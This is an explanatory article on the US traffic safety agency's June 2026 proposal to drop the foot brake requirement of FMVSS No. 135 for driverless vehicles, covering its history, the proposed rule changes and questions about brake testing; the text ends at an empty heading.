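# The US proposal of June 2026 to drop the brake pedal requirement for driverless vehicles

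## Why do federal rules require a brake pedal?

With rare exemptions, every new car sold in the United States must have a brake that the driver works by foot. This requirement comes from Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) No. 135, which covers the brake systems of cars and other light vehicles. On 25 June 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the part of the US Department of Transportation that sets and enforces vehicle safety rules, announced a proposal to amend the standard. According to NHTSA's press release, *Trump’s Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs*, the change would apply only to vehicles that a human will never drive. The proposal is a draft without legal force, so the foot brake is still required.

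### How the federal standards work

Congress created NHTSA through the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 and gave it the job of writing minimum standards for new vehicles. Standards numbered in the 100s are meant to prevent crashes and cover things like brakes, lights, mirrors and tires. Those in the 200s protect people in a crash, for example with seat belts and air bags. The Act calls for performance standards, which means that in principle NHTSA states how well a vehicle must do something and the manufacturer decides how to achieve it.

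In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet every federal standard that applies to them. NHTSA does not approve a car before it goes on sale, but it tests vehicles itself to check that they comply. According to NHTSA's *Removing Regulatory Barriers for Vehicles With Automated Driving Systems* (2019), the manufacturer must take reasonable care, and the vehicle must be one that would pass if NHTSA ran the tests in the standards. The manufacturer does not have to run those particular tests.

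Federal law forbids anyone to manufacture for sale, sell, import or put into interstate commerce a vehicle that fails a standard. A company whose car lacks a required part cannot truthfully certify that it meets the standard, however well the car drives. The company needs a formal exemption, such as the temporary, capped one that the robotaxi company Zoox received in July 2026.

### One sentence about feet

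The brake standard dates from 1995. NHTSA assumed at the time that every vehicle would have a human driver, the law firm Sidley notes in *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles*. The standard at first applied to passenger cars. A 1997 NHTSA rule, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Hydraulic Brake Systems; Passenger Car Brake Systems*, extended it to light trucks, light buses and multipurpose vehicles, a class that includes SUVs and vans. The standard covers these vehicles up to a weight of 3,500 kilograms (7,716 pounds), including the maximum load the manufacturer rates them to carry.

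Most of the text concerns performance: how quickly a vehicle must stop, and how well it must still stop when part of the brake system has failed. Section S5.3.1 instead specifies the control. Its current wording, in eCFR's *Standard No. 135; Light vehicle brake systems*, begins: "The service brakes shall be activated by means of a foot control." The service brake is the main brake, which slows and stops a moving vehicle. The section's next sentence requires a separate control for the parking brake, which the manufacturer may design for hand or foot use.

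The federal brake standard is about performance, but it also mandates a small piece of design, the foot-operated brake. In its 2019 notice, NHTSA gave three purposes for this requirement. Braking by foot lets drivers keep the best possible control of the steering. Drivers know where to find the brake in any car. A leg can also press harder than an arm, which mattered a good deal before power brakes. NHTSA conceded that some of these purposes matter less now that nearly all new vehicles have power brakes.

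All three purposes concern the human body, and none applies to a computer that sends an electrical signal to the brakes. However, NHTSA added that, before removing the requirement, it would have to consider the expectation that a human driver will reliably use the brakes to avoid obstacles. Nobody in a vehicle without a pedal can meet that expectation, so something else has to brake reliably for obstacles.

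Deleting the sentence would not be enough, because the standard refers to a driver throughout. The brake telltales (warning lights that report a fault or a state of the vehicle) must be in front of the driver and in clear view. Stopping distance is defined as starting from the point at which someone applies force to the brake control.

### Robotaxis with pedals and vehicles without them

An automated driving system (ADS) is hardware and software that do the whole task of driving, without a human driver, while the system is engaged. NHTSA takes its definition from SAE International, an engineering body that grades driving automation by level. Systems at Levels 3, 4 and 5 are ADSs. A system that works only on certain streets or in certain weather can still be an ADS.

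The federal standards neither forbid an automated driving system (ADS) nor regulate how well it drives. A company can therefore add sensors and computers to an ordinary production car and run it as a robotaxi. The car keeps its steering wheel and pedals and still complies. NHTSA's *Modernization of FMVSS No. 102 To Accommodate ADS-Equipped Vehicles* (2026), a March proposal about gear displays, restates that any vehicle with controls for a human driver, including a converted car, must continue to meet every existing requirement. Such a car must therefore have a brake pedal even if nobody ever sits in the driver's seat.

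The conflict arises only when a manufacturer designs a vehicle without manual controls. Such a vehicle may run the same software as a converted car, but it lacks the brake pedal that S5.3.1 requires.

One reason for manufacturers to leave out the brake pedal is that a passenger might press it by accident and override the ADS, a risk that Sidley mentions. Another is cost. In 2022, NHTSA estimated that omitting manual steering controls would produce a net saving of about $995 per vehicle.

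### Google's question and NHTSA's answer

On 12 November 2015 Chris Urmson, who directed Google's self-driving car project, asked NHTSA how a car without a steering wheel, accelerator or brake pedal could comply with federal safety standards. Google wanted to leave these controls out because passengers might try to override the software and make the car less safe.

Part of the difficulty was the word "driver", which the regulations define as the occupant who sits immediately behind the steering control. Google's car had no such occupant. Google suggested that NHTSA could treat provisions about a driver as irrelevant to the car, read "driver" as the software, or, where a rule concerned the driver's position, take that to mean the left front seat.

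In its reply of 4 February 2016, NHTSA (2016) accepted the software as the driver. It reasoned that if no occupant can drive the vehicle, it makes more sense to identify the driver as "whatever (as opposed to whoever) is doing the driving". According to the Los Angeles Times' *Who's the driver of that Google car?* (2016), Transportation Secretary Anthony Foxx called the concession significant but said that manufacturers still had to prove that their vehicles met federal standards. The campaign group Consumer Watchdog disagreed with NHTSA, citing reports that companies had filed in California on how often a human had to take over from the software.

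NHTSA agreed that the software could also be the driver under the brake standard, but noted that this driver had no feet or hands and that Google's design would still not comply with S5.3.1 as written. Google had said that its software could stop the car safely and meet every performance requirement. NHTSA did not dispute this, but held that the ability to meet those requirements did not exempt the design from the plain language of the clause.

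An agency may use an interpretation letter to explain what an existing rule means or to clarify a vague term, but not to change the rule's substance or contradict its clear wording. The term "foot control" is very clear. NHTSA said that changing it would require a rulemaking, the formal process of publishing a draft and taking comments, and that Google could ask for an exemption in the meantime.

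Unlike the foot brake, a steering wheel is not expressly required by any federal standard, as NHTSA agreed in the same letter, though several standards were written for vehicles that have one. The lighting standard, however, required that a person be able to cancel the turn signal with a manual control and that the driver switch the headlamp beams by hand or foot. NHTSA held that it could not interpret these requirements away either.

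NHTSA also faced a testing problem, which has outlasted the dispute over wording. Under self-certification, it can enforce a standard only if it has a way to test for compliance. Google's software might count as the driver to whom a telltale must be "visible", but NHTSA had no procedure for testing whether something is visible to software. It would not conclude that the car met requirements it could not test.

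NHTSA's legal reasoning is hard to fault. If it had read "foot control" as optional, it would have rewritten a safety standard by private letter, without public comment. But its decision left the change to rulemaking, which NHTSA acknowledged in the letter can be too slow for technology that changes quickly. It did not propose new wording for the brakes until more than ten years later.

### From the letter to the proposal

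NHTSA spent much of that time seeking public comment. A request in early 2018 drew about 100 submissions. In May 2019 it published an advance notice, which asks for views before any rule is drafted, and used the brake standard as its first example of an obstacle to vehicles without manual controls. Many companies wanted NHTSA to remove the reference to a foot control. Some safety advocates wanted it to write standards for the ADS itself instead of trimming the existing ones.

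The 2019 notice listed four ways to treat a required control. NHTSA could require the control in all vehicles, even where it was redundant; drop the requirement for all vehicles; keep it only for vehicles that people drive; or keep it for those vehicles and require a different control, one that no human operates, in the rest. The 2026 proposal comes closest to the fourth.

The first binding change, in March 2022, concerned crash protection. NHTSA's *Occupant Protection for Vehicles With Automated Driving Systems* (2022) amended the 200-series standards to suit vehicles with no steering wheel. For instance, the left front seat in such a vehicle becomes a passenger seat, and the person in it must get the same protection as the right front passenger.

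The rule matters for brakes because it introduced the term "manually operated driving controls". These are controls for an occupant's "real-time, sustained, manual manipulation" of the vehicle's steering, speed or both, placed where an occupant can use them, whether or not anyone is doing so. A robotaxi with a working pedal in front of an empty seat therefore has manually operated driving controls. A vehicle that someone can steer only by remote control from outside does not have them, because the person steering is not an occupant.

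The scope of the definition caused some disagreement. Tesla wanted NHTSA to consider controls that lock or come off, and steering by phone or tablet. The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, wanted the related definition of a driver's seat to refer only to controls with a permanent, fixed place in the vehicle. NHTSA changed neither definition. It said it meant traditional driving controls, and it put off deciding how to treat joysticks that serve as the only means of driving. Leaving that question open was tolerable in a rule about air bags and seats, but it may matter more now that the same definition would decide which vehicles need a brake pedal.

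The 2022 rule did not change the definition of "driver", so in the regulations a driver is still a vehicle occupant, despite what NHTSA had told Google about its car. The rule also left the 100-series standards unchanged, including the brake standard. NHTSA warned that a vehicle without controls might still need an exemption before anyone could sell it.

A research project ran alongside the rulemaking. NHTSA commissioned it from the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute in 2017 and released the fourth and last volume in December 2025. The agency says the project covered 81 standards, but that total adds up the figures for the four volumes (12, 18, 28 and 23), so it counts some standards more than once, including the one for brakes.

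The researchers used a method they called technical translation, which meant rewording a requirement so that it still requires the same engineering performance but doesn't refer to manual controls. Volume 3 of *FMVSS Considerations for Vehicles With Automated Driving Systems* (Chaka, Stowe and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to the text of the brake standard. Volume 4 (Stowe, Kizyma and colleagues, 2025) addressed the question NHTSA had raised with Google of how to test a car with no brake pedal.

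Stowe and colleagues converted a 2013 Cadillac SRX so that a computer could steer, accelerate, brake and change gear. They ran a selection of the standard's brake tests in two ways, with a person using video-game controls in the front passenger seat and with a script that sent commands directly to the car. Both methods worked. Tests that require a stop with part of the brake system broken were more difficult. A human test driver can ignore a warning light and keep driving, but an automated driving system that detects a brake fault may prevent the car from moving. The team concluded that testers would probably need the manufacturer's help, at least in the near term.

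This is decent evidence that the pedal is not essential for measuring how well a car stops, but it is a weaker guide to what the law should be. According to both 2025 volumes, most outside participants came from industry, and nobody had yet verified whether the suggested wording was lawful. The work was also done well before it was published. Chaka and colleagues did theirs between July 2019 and October 2020, and the draft of the fourth volume dates from March 2023. In its *Notice and Request for Comment*, signed on 11 December 2025, NHTSA asked whether the industry had changed since.

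By then NHTSA had also begun planning smaller, separate rulemakings. Since 2018 its agenda had included a single large one to cover the crash avoidance standards together. National Law Review's *NHTSA Adds Three Rulemakings That Will Impact Automated Vehicles* (2025) reported that in September 2025 the agency added separate ones for gear displays, windshields and lamps, which were easier to revise. None covered brakes, and the article listed testing without a pedal as an open question. NHTSA published its proposal for the brake standard in June 2026.

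## What would the proposal change in the brake standard?

NHTSA proposes separate brake control rules for light vehicles with manually operated driving controls and those without. Any vehicle that a person can drive from inside would still need a foot brake, but a vehicle without manual controls would not, as long as an onboard system commands the brakes. The limits on stopping distance would stay the same for both groups. The proposal would also change the rules on parking brakes, a change that has little to do with automation and would apply to ordinary cars as well.

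The table compares the present standard with the proposed one. Its entries for the proposal are based on two law firms' accounts, Sidley's and Crowell's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Both accounts paraphrase the notice and do not reproduce the regulatory text.

| Provision | Present standard, all light vehicles | Proposed, with manual driving controls | Proposed, without manual driving controls |
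|---|---|---|---|
| Service brake | Foot control | Foot control | Activation by an on-board system |
| Parking brake control | Hand or foot control | Hand or foot control | Activation by an on-board system |
| Brake warning light | In clear view of the driver | In clear view of the driver | Clearly visible from every seat |
| Light for an applied parking brake | Mandatory | Mandatory | Not mandatory |
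| Parking brake type | Friction, with mechanical retention | Any type with mechanical retention | Any type with mechanical retention |
| Parking brake hold | 5 minutes on a 20% grade, facing each way | Same | Same |

### Which vehicles would come under the new rules?

A vehicle would benefit from the new control rules only if it had no manual driving controls, however good its software is. A converted robotaxi that keeps its steering wheel and pedals would gain nothing, because NHTSA would keep every existing requirement for automated vehicles with those controls.

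Crowell describes a vehicle without manual controls as one with no steering wheel, gas pedal or brake pedal. That fits the definition NHTSA adopted in 2022, which covers controls over steering, speed or both. A manufacturer therefore could not drop the brake pedal and keep the steering wheel, because a car with only a steering wheel would still need a foot brake. A car with only an emergency pedal would probably need one too, since the pedal would let an occupant control the car's speed.

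Removing the controls would be optional. A company could keep them, for example so that staff can drive its automated cars around a depot, and certify the cars as it does today.

### Who or what may command the brakes?

Section S5.3.1 requires a foot brake and a hand or foot control for the parking brake. The proposal would limit this requirement to vehicles with manually operated driving controls. In all other vehicles, on-board systems would have to activate both brakes.

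The on-board requirement deals with a side effect of the 2022 definition, which counts a vehicle that someone steers only by remote control as having no manual controls. If NHTSA simply dropped the foot brake requirement for vehicles without manual controls, a company could certify a remotely driven vehicle whose brakes stopped working when its radio link failed.

NHTSA's notice, as quoted in AAMVA's *Comments on Modernization of FMVSS No 135 To Accommodate ADS Equipped Vehicles* (2026), excludes designs whose braking signal "can only be sent from outside the vehicle". AAMVA is the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators, whose members license drivers and register vehicles in the United States and Canada.

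Because of the word "only" in the wording that AAMVA quotes, a remote operator could still tell a vehicle to stop, provided that the vehicle's own driving system can also brake it. The trade magazine Automotive Testing Technology International instead describes the proposal as a ban on all remote braking signals. AAMVA agrees that a remote signal should not be the sole means of braking. It also wants remote operators to hold suitable driving credentials wherever they are located, and it opposes any removal of manual brake controls because of concerns about emergencies.

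### What replaces the pedal?

The rest of the standard also depends on the pedal. The current text uses the term "service brake control" many times without defining it, presumably because in 1995 it could only mean the pedal. One clause requires a vehicle to meet all the performance requirements for the service brake using only that control. Another covers regenerative braking, in which an electric car's motor slows the car and recharges the battery. Regenerative braking counts as part of the service brake only if applying the service brake control triggers it automatically. In a car with no pedal, it would be unclear what "service brake control" meant in either clause.

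NHTSA therefore proposes to define "service brake control". By Crowell's account, this is the traditional pedal in a vehicle with a driver. In an automated vehicle without manual controls, it is the component that turns an electronic command from the ADS into physical braking force. One example is a linear actuator, a device that pushes or pulls in a straight line, much as a foot pushes a pedal. In a car with hydraulic brakes, the actuator could press on the master cylinder, which puts the brake fluid under pressure. The rest of the brake system, from there to the wheels, could be the same as in an ordinary car.

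Under the definition, the brake system begins where a command arrives, so the brake standard would cover the hardware that carries out a command but not the software's decision to give one. NHTSA would also measure stopping distance from the moment the ADS transmits its command, rather than from the moment someone applies force to the brake control, as it does now.

### Warning lights for passengers

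Every light vehicle must currently have at least one visual brake warning "mounted in front of and in clear view of the driver", according to the eCFR text. The standard lists seven conditions that must turn the warning on, some of which apply only to certain types of brake. They include a serious loss of brake fluid or pressure, an electrical fault in the antilock system, a failing power supply to electrically operated brakes, and an applied parking brake.

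NHTSA proposes that in vehicles without manual controls, the brake warning light be clearly visible to occupants in all designated seating positions. These vehicles have no driver's seat, which NHTSA's 2022 rule defines as one "providing immediate access to manually operated driving controls", according to a summary by the law firm Jones Day, *Regulatory Fast Lane* (2022). One light might be enough if everyone faces forward, but a cabin in which passengers face each other would probably need at least two.

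Some stakeholders had told NHTSA that only the ADS needs this information in a driverless vehicle. The Drive's *Traffic Regulators Vow to Unleash ‘Innovation’ by Eliminating Robotaxi Brake Pedals* quotes a passage of the notice in which NHTSA "tentatively disagrees". According to Sidley, NHTSA's reason is that passengers need the information to decide whether and how to use the vehicle.

That is a good reason before a ride begins, since someone who sees a brake warning on getting in can get out and order another car. It is weaker once the vehicle is moving, because a passenger cannot work the brakes and depends on how the ADS responds to the fault. An ADS that detects a brake fault may also keep the vehicle from setting off, a possibility the Virginia Tech researchers encountered when they planned their tests. In that case, passengers would mainly learn from the light why the car is not moving.

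NHTSA is also asking for comments on whether other alerts, such as app notifications or messages inside the vehicle, would inform passengers better than a telltale. An app could warn a passenger before the car arrives. But it might not reach the other people in the car, or a passenger whose phone is dead, so it seems more useful as an addition to the telltale than as a replacement.

NHTSA would no longer require vehicles without manual controls to have a light that comes on when the parking brake is applied. In an ordinary car, this light helps keep the driver from setting off with the brake on. According to both law firms, NHTSA reasons that an ADS monitors the parking brake as part of its normal operation.

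This need not conflict with NHTSA's view that informing the ADS of a fault is not enough, because an applied parking brake is a normal state of the vehicle and passengers have nothing to decide about it. If a brake warning lit up at every pick-up, they might also learn to ignore it.

The proposal would also rename the "brake system warning indicator" as the "brake system warning telltale" to match Standard No. 101, which covers controls and displays.

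Some of the standard's other references to a driver cause no difficulty because the standard already allows an alternative. Manufacturers must provide a way to tell when the brake linings are worn, but they can choose either a device that warns the driver or a visual check from outside or underneath the vehicle. The warning lights must also come on briefly to show that they work, and manufacturers can make this happen automatically at start-up or when the driver presses a button.

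### Parking brakes in all new cars

Section S5.2 requires a parking brake "of a friction type with solely mechanical means to retain engagement". NHTSA would delete the friction requirement for every light vehicle, whether a person or a computer drives it, and keep the requirement for mechanical retention. Sidley points out that the change may benefit makers of conventional vehicles who have wanted more freedom in parking brake design.

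A friction brake holds a car by pressing one surface against another, such as pads against a disc. A mechanical drivetrain lock, the alternative Sidley mentions, keeps one of the parts that carry power to the wheels from turning.

The friction requirement predates Standard No. 135. In a letter written before that standard became mandatory, NHTSA explained that it had modeled the requirement on one in Standard No. 105, the earlier standard for hydraulic brakes. The older requirement dates from a time when drivers might have needed the parking brake as an emergency brake if the main one failed. Friction matters for that job because a friction brake can slow a moving car gradually, while a lock is suited to holding a stopped car.

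Manufacturers can already use a lock alongside a friction brake. Volkswagen asked NHTSA about an electronic parking brake that combines the two, and NHTSA (2024) replied that the system appeared to comply. It noted that the regulations define a parking brake as "a mechanism designed to prevent the movement of a stationary motor vehicle". Volkswagen could rely on both parts together in the compliance test, because the test procedure does not require friction alone to hold the vehicle. The amendment would let manufacturers leave out the friction brake.

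Mechanical retention means that the brake must stay engaged without relying on fluid, air or electricity. An electric motor may apply the brake, as it does in many current cars, but a brake that needed current to stay engaged could release the car if the battery went flat. Crowell reports that such fully electric parking brakes would still not be permitted.

The hold test would remain as well. It works like this:

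1. Testers load the vehicle to its maximum rated weight and drive it onto a 20% grade, a slope that rises one meter for every five meters of horizontal distance.
2. They hold it there with the service brake and put the transmission in neutral, so that the gearbox cannot help to hold the car.
3. They apply the parking brake and release the service brake.
4. The vehicle must stand still for five minutes. If it moves at first, the testers may reapply the parking brake up to twice.
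5. They repeat the test with the vehicle facing the other way.

The current test procedure also limits the force a tester may apply to the parking brake to 400 newtons (90 pounds) by hand or 500 newtons (112 pounds) by foot. These limits can't be applied to a vehicle without a hand or foot control.

Dropping the friction requirement would let manufacturers remove a backup for the main brakes. If the main brakes failed in an ordinary car whose parking brake was only a lock, the driver could not use the parking brake to slow down. An ADS might also use a friction parking brake as a backup, and it could not use a lock that way.

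However, the standard has another safeguard against brake failure. If one hydraulic circuit fails, the rest of the service brake must still stop the car from 100 km/h (62 mph) within 168 meters (551 feet), compared with 70 meters (230 feet) when everything works. This backup is probably the best support for NHTSA's conclusion, as reported by Sidley, that the friction requirement is unnecessarily restrictive.

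### Corrections to the old text

Some of the amendments only tidy up the standard. NHTSA would remove test provisions that predate the adoption of antilock brakes, reword some passages in plain language and correct old typographical errors in the figures for brake temperature and pedal force.

The present text contains errors in its test conditions. Several tests call for an initial brake temperature of at most 65 °C and at most 100 °C, and for a pedal force of at most 65 newtons and at most 500 newtons. As written, the higher limit in each pair is redundant. The lower one was presumably meant as a minimum, which would give ranges of 65 to 100 °C and 65 to 500 newtons.

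### NHTSA's reasons and the question of cost

NHTSA's main reason for the proposal is that a brake pedal serves no purpose in a vehicle that no human will drive. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said the agency was tearing down "pointless barriers to innovative designs" while strengthening the safety requirements that matter. This proposal, though, would not change the central safety requirement, stopping distance.

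NHTSA also argues that a pedal could do harm. Jalopnik's *NHTSA's Plan For Autonomous Car Brakes Will Turn Us All Into Nervous* quotes the notice on the risk of "intentional or unintentional misuse by a vehicle passenger". For example, a child might step on the pedal, or a drunk passenger might stamp on it with another car close behind on a highway.

Accidents of this kind are plausible, but neither Crowell nor Sidley reports figures on how often passengers misuse a pedal. The argument is also stronger for letting manufacturers remove the pedal than for requiring them to. Converted robotaxis have working pedals, and NHTSA does not propose removing them.

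A passenger might also have a good reason to brake. NHTSA expects manufacturers to provide another way to direct the vehicle to stop, but it does not propose to require one.

NHTSA says in its official summary that the rule would remove "unnecessary regulatory burdens and costs without detriment to vehicle safety". The summary contains no dollar figure, and neither law firm reports one. NHTSA's 2022 estimate of the saving from omitting manual steering controls cannot be applied directly to brakes.

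An automated vehicle needs hardware that brakes on an electronic command whether or not it has a pedal. Leaving out the manual controls would save only the cost of those controls and the parts that connect them to the brakes, minus the cost of any extra indicator lights. A manufacturer may gain more from no longer having to seek an exemption from the foot brake requirement than from these savings.

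## How would the brakes of a car without a pedal be tested?

A car without a brake pedal would have to stop within the same distances as any other car, but an electronic command would start each test stop instead of a driver's foot. The manufacturer would specify the command, and NHTSA would measure stopping distance from the moment the automated driving system sends it. The hard part is independently confirming what the command was and when the system sent it.

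### The present test

The standard's basic brake test is the cold effectiveness test, although "cold" here means brakes at 65 to 100 °C (149 to 212 °F). Under the procedure in eCFR, testers first wear in the brakes with 200 moderate stops from 80 km/h (50 mph). The test itself works like this:

1. On a dry, nearly level track with good grip, the driver takes the car slightly above 100 km/h (62 mph), lets it coast and shifts into neutral.
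2. At 100 km/h the driver presses the pedal and stops in the shortest distance possible, using no more than 500 newtons (112 pounds) of force.
3. The car must stay inside a lane 3.5 meters (11.5 feet) wide. No wheel may lock for more than 0.1 seconds while the car is moving faster than 15 km/h (9 mph).
4. The driver makes six stops with the car fully loaded and six with it lightly loaded. At least one stop in each set must be no longer than 70 meters (230 feet).

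The limit on pedal force presumably keeps manufacturers from building brakes that only a strong driver could use. A force of 500 newtons is about the weight of a 50-kilogram (110-pound) person.

Some vehicles, such as low-speed shuttles, cannot reach 100 km/h. Testers run these at a multiple of 5 km/h that is 4 to 8 km/h below their top speed, and a formula gives the limit:

S ≤ 0.10V + 0.0060V²

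S is the stopping distance in meters and V is the test speed in km/h. At 100 km/h the formula gives 10 + 60 = 70 meters. A shuttle with a top speed of 56 km/h (35 mph) would brake from 50 km/h and have to stop within 20 meters (66 feet).

The first part of the formula, 0.10V, is the distance a vehicle covers in 0.36 seconds at constant speed, which allows some time for the brakes to take hold. The second part is the distance it then needs to stop if it brakes steadily at about 6.4 m/s².

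When part of the system has failed, or the brakes are hot, the limits are longer.

| Condition | Limit from 100 km/h | Formula for slower vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Cold brakes, everything working | 70 m (230 ft) | 0.10V + 0.0060V² |
| Engine off | 70 m (230 ft) | 0.10V + 0.0060V² |
| Antilock system failed | 85 m (279 ft) | 0.10V + 0.0075V² |
| Hot brakes | 89 m (292 ft) | 0.10V + 0.0079V² |
| System that balances front and rear braking failed | 110 m (361 ft) | 0.10V + 0.0100V² |
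| One hydraulic circuit failed | 168 m (551 ft) | 0.10V + 0.0158V² |
| Brake power or power assist failed | 168 m (551 ft) | 0.10V + 0.0158V² |

Electrically operated brakes undergo a further test, which matters for driverless vehicles. With the battery nearly empty, the vehicle makes ten stops from 100 km/h, and at least two must be within 70 meters.

### What replaces the force of a foot?

Sidley reports that the test for vehicles without manual controls would use the manufacturer's specifications for brake control input in place of pedal force. The proposal would still require the vehicle to make a physical stop. NHTSA had considered more radical changes in 2019, when it listed six possible approaches to testing such vehicles, including computer simulation and a review of technical documents.

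A driver's foot applies force to a pedal, but an electronic braking command can take several forms. Ganesh M Shete, a vehicle compliance specialist writing in Automotive Testing Technology International, gives three examples: a target rate of deceleration, a request for a certain braking torque, and a target position for the actuator that works the master cylinder. According to Shete, the industry has not agreed on which signal matches a human driver's panic stop. Each manufacturer would have to define a "maximum input" and show that it represents a worst-case emergency stop.

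Under the current standard, testers already follow the manufacturer's recommendations when they inflate the tires, charge an electric car's batteries and adjust the brakes. But those settings only prepare the car for the test, while the brake command largely determines how the car stops.

For the cold test, the exact size of the command may not matter much. *Consumer Braking Information* describes an older series of brake tests in which drivers sometimes pressed far harder than the target force of 500 newtons. The extra force did not change the stopping distance, because the antilock system limited the braking. Any command strong enough to activate the antilock system should therefore produce about the same stopping distance. A manufacturer that specified a weaker command would only make the test harder to pass.

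A deceleration target is less suitable. When Stowe and colleagues used a script to run their converted Cadillac, they replaced pedal force with a target of 5.5 m/s², roughly the steady deceleration needed to stop in 70 meters. They noted that such a target may not show how hard the car could brake in a real emergency. It also fits poorly with the current rule that the tester stop the car in the shortest distance possible.

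The command in the test may also differ from the commands the ADS sends in traffic. One company in the Virginia Tech research had limited the deceleration of its main brakes, partly for passenger comfort. If a test command bypassed such a limit, the test would measure the hardware's capability rather than the braking passengers would experience. This is a good reason to require the specified input to be one the ADS can send on the road. NHTSA says only that the update ensures these vehicles "can physically stop when commanded", and is working separately on tests of driving decisions.

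Computer control makes tests more repeatable, which matters because the law requires tests to give identical results under identical conditions. In the Virginia Tech team's reduced-speed trials, stopping times varied by up to 8% around the average with a human at the controls and by up to 3% with a script. But the script did not guarantee good braking. At full speed, its cold stop took about a second longer than its stops with a simulated fault.

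### When does the clock start?

Crowell reports that NHTSA regards the two starting points, force on the pedal and the ADS's electronic command, as functionally equivalent for evaluating safety.

A simplified example shows how much the starting point matters. Suppose that a car travels at 100 km/h, or 27.8 m/s, and that its brakes, once they take hold, slow it at a steady 6 m/s². The total distance is

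S = vt + v²/2a

where v is the speed, t is the delay between the command and the braking, and a is the deceleration. The braking alone takes 27.8² ÷ 12, or 64.3 meters. The car also covers 2.8 meters for every tenth of a second of delay.

| Delay after the command | Distance during the delay | Braking distance | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 m | 64.3 m | 64.3 m | Pass |
| 0.2 s | 5.6 m | 64.3 m | 69.9 m | Pass |
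| 0.3 s | 8.3 m | 64.3 m | 72.6 m | Fail |

The longest delay this car can have and still pass is just over 0.2 seconds. A car that brakes at 8 m/s² needs only 48.2 meters to stop once the brakes take hold, so it could pass with a delay of almost 0.8 seconds. The test limits the combined effect of delay and weak braking, so a car with strong brakes can pass despite a slow response.

The test would not count the time the software spends detecting a hazard and deciding to brake. If that took half a second, the car would travel another 13.9 meters (46 feet) before measurement began. The present test also leaves out human drivers' reaction time, which passes before they touch the pedal.

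NHTSA's comparison is sound in this respect, because in both cases the timing excludes the decision to brake and includes the response of the brakes. With a human driver, however, timing starts only when the foot presses the pedal, so it excludes the movement of the leg. In a car without a pedal, an actuator replaces the leg, and timing starts before the actuator moves, which makes the new definition slightly stricter. On the other hand, the timing for a human driver includes the moment the foot needs to build up to full force, while a computer can command full braking in its first message.

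A larger uncertainty is which message counts as the command. In an automated car, one computer might plan the stop, another might turn the plan into a target deceleration, and a brake controller might turn that target into pressure. If the clock started at the last message, any earlier delay would go uncounted. In the example above, leaving out a tenth of a second would turn a fail at 72.6 meters into a pass at 69.9. The two starting points are equivalent only if the final rule starts the clock at the same point in this chain for every manufacturer.

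### Access to the signal

A test laboratory measures pedal force by attaching its own sensor to the pedal. Without a pedal, it would have to send commands over the vehicle's internal network and record them alongside speed and deceleration. Shete points out that outside laboratories would need the manufacturer's proprietary signal dictionaries, which define the network's messages.

NHTSA's checks on self-certified cars are less independent if the manufacturer supplies the command and the means of reading it, because a mistake in the manufacturer's documents could affect both its own tests and NHTSA's.

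Testers could still measure brake-line pressure and the car's deceleration themselves, as the Virginia Tech team did in addition to recording the command. If pressure rose almost as soon as the command was supposedly sent, testers would have reason to suspect that timing had started too late.

### Hot brakes

The choice of signal matters more in the test for fade, the loss of braking power as brakes heat up. Testers slow the car from 120 km/h (75 mph) to half that speed 15 times, starting every 45 seconds, and then make two full stops from 100 km/h. In the first, the average pedal force may not exceed the average in the best cold stop with a full load, and the car must stop within a distance based on 60% of the deceleration in that cold stop. Because the driver presses no harder than before, any serious fade lengthens the stop.

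A computer that aims for a set deceleration would mask this effect by raising the brake pressure as the brakes faded. Shete asks whether testers should leave this compensation on, as part of the system under test, or switch it off to see how the hardware performs, and says that the proposal does not settle the question.

Leaving it on seems better for measuring stopping distance, because that is how the car will brake on the road. But the car might then pass while using nearly all its available brake pressure, leaving little for a longer descent or a heavier load. Recording the pressure during both the cold and the hot stops would show this without disabling anything. The requirement that at least one of the two hot stops also be within 89 meters would still apply.

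### Tests with a failed part

An ADS may prevent a car from driving with a known brake fault, so the companies in the Virginia Tech research had to work around their own safety systems. One company used a wireless switch to cut power to its main brake controller after braking had begun. The car hardly slowed for a little less than 0.1 seconds, and then the backup brakes took over. At 100 km/h, that delay would add less than 2.8 meters to the stopping distance.

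The experimenter operated the switch by hand after seeing the brake lights come on, so the timing varied. In one run, the fault came before the braking started, and the gap did not appear. A repeatable test would need the fault to occur at the same point each time. Another company did this by having software trigger it just before the brakes came on.

That company's car stopped sooner with its main brake unit disabled than with everything working, because the main system eased off towards the end of the stop for comfort while the backup kept braking hard. The 168-meter limit was meant for cars that brake much worse after a failure, so a car with a complete second system meets it very easily. For such a car, the test mostly confirms that the backup switches on. After seeing these results, industry participants and NHTSA questioned whether the current failure tests still check the brakes effectively.

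### Cybersecurity

One company in the Virginia Tech research was developing a steering wheel, pedals and other ordinary controls that testers could install in its driverless vehicle. Testers could then follow much of the existing procedure, but the connection between these controls and the vehicle might also let an attacker command the brakes. Stowe and colleagues warned that such an interface creates an "attack surface", a possible way into the system that the vehicle might not otherwise have.

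The company that triggered faults through software used a test interface that its normal vehicles do not have. This keeps an extra point of access out of cars on the road, but it also means that the test car differs slightly from the cars customers ride in. NHTSA would need some assurance that both brake the same way.

Before NHTSA published the proposal, a blogger on industrial security asked for cybersecurity controls in the revised standard but did not really expect any (Chemical Facility Security News, *OMB Approves NHTSA FMVSS 135 ADS NPMR*, 2026). Neither Sidley nor Crowell mentions such controls in its account of the proposal. The proposed requirement for on-board activation does not by itself protect the vehicle's network from intrusion.

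## Where does the proposal stand, and what must happen before it is binding?

As of 3 December 2026, more than three months after the comment period ended, NHTSA had not issued a final rule on the amendment. New light vehicles therefore still needed a foot brake unless they had an exemption.

NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, told a recent agency workshop that its engineers and lawyers were working on final rules for vehicles without manual controls, and that the rules should come soon. The Chinese technology news site IT之家 reported his remarks in *美国无方向盘无踏板自动驾驶车辆联邦法规即将落地，特斯拉Cybercab合规路径将明确* (2026). The article says NHTSA has proposed amending six standards for such vehicles, but it gives no date for any final rule and does not discuss the brake standard separately.

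### The record so far

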